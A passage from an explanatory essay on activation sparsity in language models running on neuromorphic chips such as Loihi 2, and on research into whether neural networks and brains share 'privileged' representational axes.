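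In a network that steers a car from video, setting the units' thresholds layer by layer reduced the number of messages by only about a fifth, but the network ran 2.2 times as fast, mainly because the work was more evenly divided. The units send only the changes in their values between video frames, so a unit that stays at a high value sends almost nothing. The cost of sending messages therefore depends more on how much a unit's value changes than on how high it is, as with bit flips on a GPU.

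### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, put a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips, one for each block of the model. They left out the embeddings and the final step that predicts the next token. The model generated 41.5 tokens a second and used 405 millijoules per token.

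While the model generates text, only one of the 24 chips works at a time, yet total power works out to about 17 W. When the model reads a prompt, all 24 chips work at once, and total power is still only about 25 W. Most of the power used during generation is therefore probably drawn whether or not the chips are active, whereas most of the brain's signalling energy depends on neural activity.

In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter and colleagues trained the same model to be quieter. Before each weight matrix, they pass every activation x through a threshold Δ, which the model learns separately for each matrix:

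sign(x) × ReLU(|x| − Δ)

With Δ = 0.5, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0, and −2 becomes −1.5. Many of these matrices take their input from the residual stream. RMSNorm would allow those input vectors to be rotated, but the threshold doesn't, so it makes the stream's coordinates special.

They also add a penalty to the loss. Up to a factor that sets its strength, each activation x that remains after the threshold contributes

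1 − e^(−10|x|)

This penalty is 0 for a silent unit, 0.63 at an activation of 0.1, and almost 1 for any activation above 0.5. Its total is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active units, as is the chip's workload, whereas an L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the activations. It also strongly favours concentrating activity in a few units. In the earlier four-unit example, the penalty is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and almost 4 for (½, ½, ½, ½), while the L1 penalties are 1 and 2. The penalty is heavier in layers where a zero saves more operations, so here the designers have built an estimate of the hardware's workload into the loss.

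The table shows the share of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) that a chip could skip because the activation is zero. Accuracy is averaged over four tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Model | Operations the chip could skip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million parameters, original | 10.9% | 41.9% |
| With ReLU in place of SiLU | 21.6% | 41.5% |
| With thresholds and a weaker penalty | 64.3% | 41.2% |
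| With thresholds and a stronger penalty | 76.2% | 39.7% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, original | 12.1% | 50.6% |
| With thresholds and the weaker penalty | 61.5% | 48.5% |

ReLU zeroes 88% of the inputs to the feed-forward layers' down matrices, but those matrices account for too few of the operations for this to save much overall. Applying thresholds throughout the model saves far more, although the strongest setting lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

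Richter and colleagues counted these zeros in trained models, but they didn't run the sparse model on Loihi 2. They projected its speed from Abreu and colleagues' measurements of the dense one:

sparse speed = dense speed × 1/r × 1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ)

Here r and ρ are the shares of operations and of messages between chips, respectively, that remain. With r = 0.20 (leaving out the final prediction step) and ρ = 0.67, generation becomes 5.4 times as fast, at 224 tokens a second, and energy per token falls from 405 to 75 mJ. For reading a prompt, the projected gain is only 3.5-fold, because the slowest block limits the speed and 31% of its operations remain.

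The projection assumes that time falls in proportion to the remaining operations. Yik and colleagues found that this stops being true once the busiest core has few operations left, because every unit still has to compute its output. The projection also keeps power constant, so all its energy savings come from finishing sooner, as nearly all the savings did in Cetin and colleagues' GPU measurements. Because the 24 chips draw so much power regardless of activity, an active unit adds energy mostly by keeping them running longer.

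Comparisons between kinds of chip are even weaker evidence of how much energy activity uses. In an audio task, *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) estimates that Loihi 2 used 3 to 32 times less energy than a small Nvidia GPU, depending on how the GPU grouped its inputs. But Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, while the GPU used 32-bit numbers.

### The nearest thing to a price per spike

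Direct measurements exist for smaller networks. Yik and colleagues trained an image classifier for the AKD1000 with a penalty on activations. It ran 4.3 times as fast as the version without the penalty and used 4.4 times less energy, at the same accuracy. Here too, almost all of the energy saving came from the shorter running time.

Speck differs in that its units send spikes, so a more active unit sends more of them, and its cores go idle independently when nothing arrives. Its energy use fell steadily as activity fell. When Yik and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on the operations that spikes trigger, it used about a third less energy with almost no change in speed or accuracy. Energy use on Speck grows with a unit's activity, depends on which units are active, and affects training through the penalty. But Speck has only nine cores and runs small classifiers for event cameras,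 which report changes in brightness. The experiments also measured only accuracy, time and energy, not what the units respond to.

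## Comparing the axes of brains and networks with one test

If brains had special axes only because each spike uses energy, networks trained without a penalty on activity should have arbitrary axes. Two networks trained separately would then have unrelated axes, and rotating one network's axes would not change how well its units match the other's. The same test can compare two brains, or a brain and a network.

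Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report this test for both brains and artificial networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They first posted the work in 2024, and a journal published the full paper in 2026.

### Matching units, then rotating them

The researchers present the same images, sounds or sentences to both systems. They use some of these stimuli to match each unit in the second system with the unit in the first whose responses correlate best with its own. The score is the average correlation between matched units on the remaining stimuli. They then rotate the first system's activations and repeat the procedure, including the matching. Rotation doesn't change how far apart the responses to any two stimuli are, so a lower score must come from the change of axes.

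Suppose two independent features, x and y, have equal variance. One network represents them as (x, y) and another as (y, x). Matching ignores the order of the units, so the average correlation is 1. If we rotate the first network's code by 45 degrees, its units represent (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, and neither correlates more strongly than 0.71 with x or y.

A random rotation lowers the match score more when there are more units. For 768 independent units, the best match after rotation would have a correlation of only about 0.12. Units in real networks aren't independent, so rotated axes can still match quite well. The drop in the score after rotation therefore matters more than the score itself.

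A fall means that the same axes recur in separate systems. It doesn't show that each unit has one meaning, because two networks whose matching units responded to the same five unrelated features would get a perfect score. The test would also miss axes that are special within each network but differ between networks.

An older version of the test, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counted the visual concepts that matched single units in image classifiers before and after their layers were rotated. The count fell significantly, even though a rotated layer is just as useful for telling images apart.

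### Vision, hearing and sensory cortex

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) had already reported the effect in image classifiers trained from different random seeds. The classifiers matched best on their original axes, and the match gradually worsened as the researchers rotated one classifier's axes further.

Khosla and colleagues extended this to vision and hearing networks with different architectures and training objectives, and to the sensory cortex of different individuals. In each case the axes were consistent across systems. The brain's axes also matched those of networks trained on the same sense.

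Standard training for such networks doesn't penalize activity, so privileged axes can form without an energy cost per spike. Their existence in the brain is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that an energy cost produced them. The cost could still matter in brains. An activation function and an energy cost might each be enough to produce privileged axes, or they might work together, as nonnegativity and the activity cost do in Whittington and colleagues' theorem.

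Khosla and colleagues also report that the privileged axes keep fewer neurons active and reduce the wiring needed downstream. An energy cost would favour both, but they found both in the artificial networks too, so a network can develop them without any pressure to save energy during training.

### An earlier result that seemed to disagree

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, asked two easily confused questions: whether a network depends on its particular axes, and whether separately trained networks learn the same ones.

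For the first, they took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and rotated the values entering the first layer's activation function. They froze that layer, retrained the rest of the network, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. The later layers couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

For the second, they paired units across networks trained from different starting points. The correlation between paired units was well below a perfect match, and it hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that only some sets of axes work, but that there are many such sets and training doesn't lead to any particular one.

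The first answer fits Khosla and colleagues' findings well. The second fits better than it seems, because a match that is far from perfect can still be better than the match after a rotation. Brown and colleagues didn't measure the match after a rotation for these pairs. Brown and colleagues also found that the axes of two networks matched much better when both used the same frozen early blocks. Some of the differences between networks therefore seem to start in the early layers, with later layers building on the axes they receive.

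### Partially canonical axes in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the test on 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They looked at the residual stream, where the rotation argument predicts no special axes at all. Each model read 627 sentences, and the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, leaving out the first token because its extreme values inflated the results.

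They compared one small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy trained from a different seed. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia copies had the highest correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similar amount, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared architecture.

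The researchers then matched the models to brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Rotating the models' axes reduced the average correlation by 17% in one experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by 27% in another, from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The researchers counted strong negative correlations as matches in this analysis. When they allowed only positive correlations, the effect in the second experiment became marginal, which de Varda and colleagues attribute to an artifact in the largest GPT-2 model.

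Rotation also weakened the match between single coordinates and linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

To test the models' own axes, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best matches the brain scans. The models' own axes would do no better than a random rotation if they were arbitrary, and no rotation would improve on them if they were fully "canonical". The table gives the average correlations with the brain scans across all parts of the language areas, not only the most reliable ones.

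| Experiment | Random rotation | Models' own axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The models' own axes scored about a third of the way from random to the best rotation, which the researchers call "partially canonical". The gap to the best rotation was larger for linguistic properties. A single rotation chosen for all the properties did nearly as well as a separate one for each, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78.

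That ceiling is generous, though, because the tests used only 23 labels and ratings. A residual stream has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, more than enough for one rotation to give each property its own. If a model represents many more features than it has coordinates, no rotation could do this for all of them.

de Varda and colleagues also followed five sizes of Pythia model through training. At the start, the models' own axes beat random ones by only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. By the end the difference was 0.014, and most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. That is long after the outlier coordinates settled in the Pythia model that McClendon and colleagues followed, so outliers probably aren't the main cause.

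In the larger models, the raw correlation peaked within the first 2,000 steps and then fell, while the advantage over random axes kept growing. A raw correlation depends on much more than the axes, so something similar may explain why Brown and colleagues' untrained networks matched better than their trained ones.

The axes of sensory cortex and vision networks are much closer to their best possible rotation than those of the language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each unit to serve more purposes. But the vision networks' layers apply an elementwise function, unlike the language models' residual stream, so testing the language models' feed-forward units would make the comparison fairer.

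### What a match with a brain scan means

The scans used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel was about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres, enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons, and processing blurred the images further. A voxel can respond more to one kind of sentence only if neurons with similar responses lie close together.

A match between a model's coordinate and a voxel therefore depends partly on how the cortex arranges its neurons. Limits on the length of wiring could produce such an arrangement without any energy cost on firing. We also can't tell from the voxel data whether each neuron inside has a single meaning. The voxels are very noisy, which helps to explain the low scores. Even for the most reliable voxels, responses correlated between sessions at only about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

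Recordings from individual neurons avoid the pooling, but how well they match a model can depend on which is used to predict the other. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes a York University study that compared vision models' activations for 1,320 images with recordings from neurons in primate brains. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features poorly. Comparisons between two brains didn't show this imbalance. De Varda and colleagues' score matches each voxel to the best coordinate in the model, so model coordinates with no counterpart in the brain don't lower it.

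### Whether the task fixes the axes

Separately trained networks might have similar axes because few other axes would let them perform the task. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this idea into theorems. The harder the task, the fewer networks of a given size can perform it, and the more alike those networks have to be.

Their first theorem concerns two networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it. Suppose a linear map plus a constant converts one network's values into the other's both just before one activation function and just before the next. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in what the next layer receives, where the unit's input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt a graph, but it can't remove a kink or move it to a different input. So every unit that contributes a kink in one network needs a counterpart in the other.

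For example, ReLU(x) has a kink where x = 0. ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y) have kinks only along the two diagonals, so no linear combination of them can equal ReLU(x).

The guarantee covers only as many units as the task requires. If a layer has d units and any network needs at least m useful ones to perform the task, at least m/d of the layer's units must have counterparts. In a layer of 1,000 units, that minimum is 60% if the task needs 600 units and 5% if it needs 50.

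A second theorem drops the assumption that the networks are similar at each layer. It requires only their final layers to be similar, provided that the networks contain no redundant units and their weights avoid certain rare combinations. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their width, because models keep improving as they get bigger. But they haven't measured this, and Bird's autoencoders duplicated a feature across several axes.

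The proof depends on the kinks in the activation function, so this isn't quite an alternative to the activation function as an explanation. A linear network has no kinks, so its axes stay arbitrary however hard the task is. An activation function makes certain axes special, and a hard task can then determine what the units on those axes respond to.

When a task makes no use of the kinks, it doesn't determine which directions the units prefer. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* describes four ReLU units that encode a point on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A later layer can recover the point exactly however the four directions are rotated together, because the kinks of opposite units cancel: ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. An energy penalty wouldn't determine the orientation either if all points on the circle are equally common. A task that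 treated some directions differently, such as upright and sideways images, could determine it.

For transformers, the theory predicts matching axes among feed-forward units but not in the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why an earlier study of vision transformers found no privileged axes there. The theory doesn't explain de Varda and colleagues' small effect. They suggest that the Adam optimizer may be responsible, and that a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few feed-forward units could take on those units' responses. They haven't tested either idea.

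### Experiments that could separate the causes

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The networks trained to match were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers take this as evidence that activation functions make some axes better for the task. But their measure of matching also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so the networks trained to avoid the reference axes may have lost useful information as well as good axes.

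A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and change only the activation function. Matching axes should move to the function's new directions with Bird's rotated version, and should disappear with the rotation-symmetric version, however hard the task is.

The opposite experiment would keep the activation function and make the task harder. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that more units would then match. The closest evidence they cite is from recurrent networks. On harder tasks, the way these networks' activity changed over time was more similar across random seeds, even though their weights were less similar. This evidence is about the networks' overall dynamics, so it doesn't settle the question for single units.

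The test would also have to keep the inputs the same. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data share many of the directions they use to represent natural images. Keeping fewer than ten of the most widely shared directions in each network hardly changed its similarity to the brain. These directions needn't line up with units, but the finding suggests that some of the agreement one might credit to the task comes from the natural images.

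Two language models trained with OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rescaling on rotated axes, are the obvious choice for testing the residual stream. If Adam causes the small preference that de Varda and colleagues found in the stream's own coordinates, that preference should be absent in these models.

Saving energy could also affect the axes by limiting the number of neurons. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains have few redundant neurons because this saves energy. The saving would come from the energy neurons use at rest, and a hard task would then determine the axes of the remaining neurons, regardless of how much energy each spike uses. To isolate the effect of the energy used by spikes, researchers could train the same vision network with and without a penalty on activity, keep its width and accuracy equal, and test which version's units better match individual neurons in the visual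 cortex.
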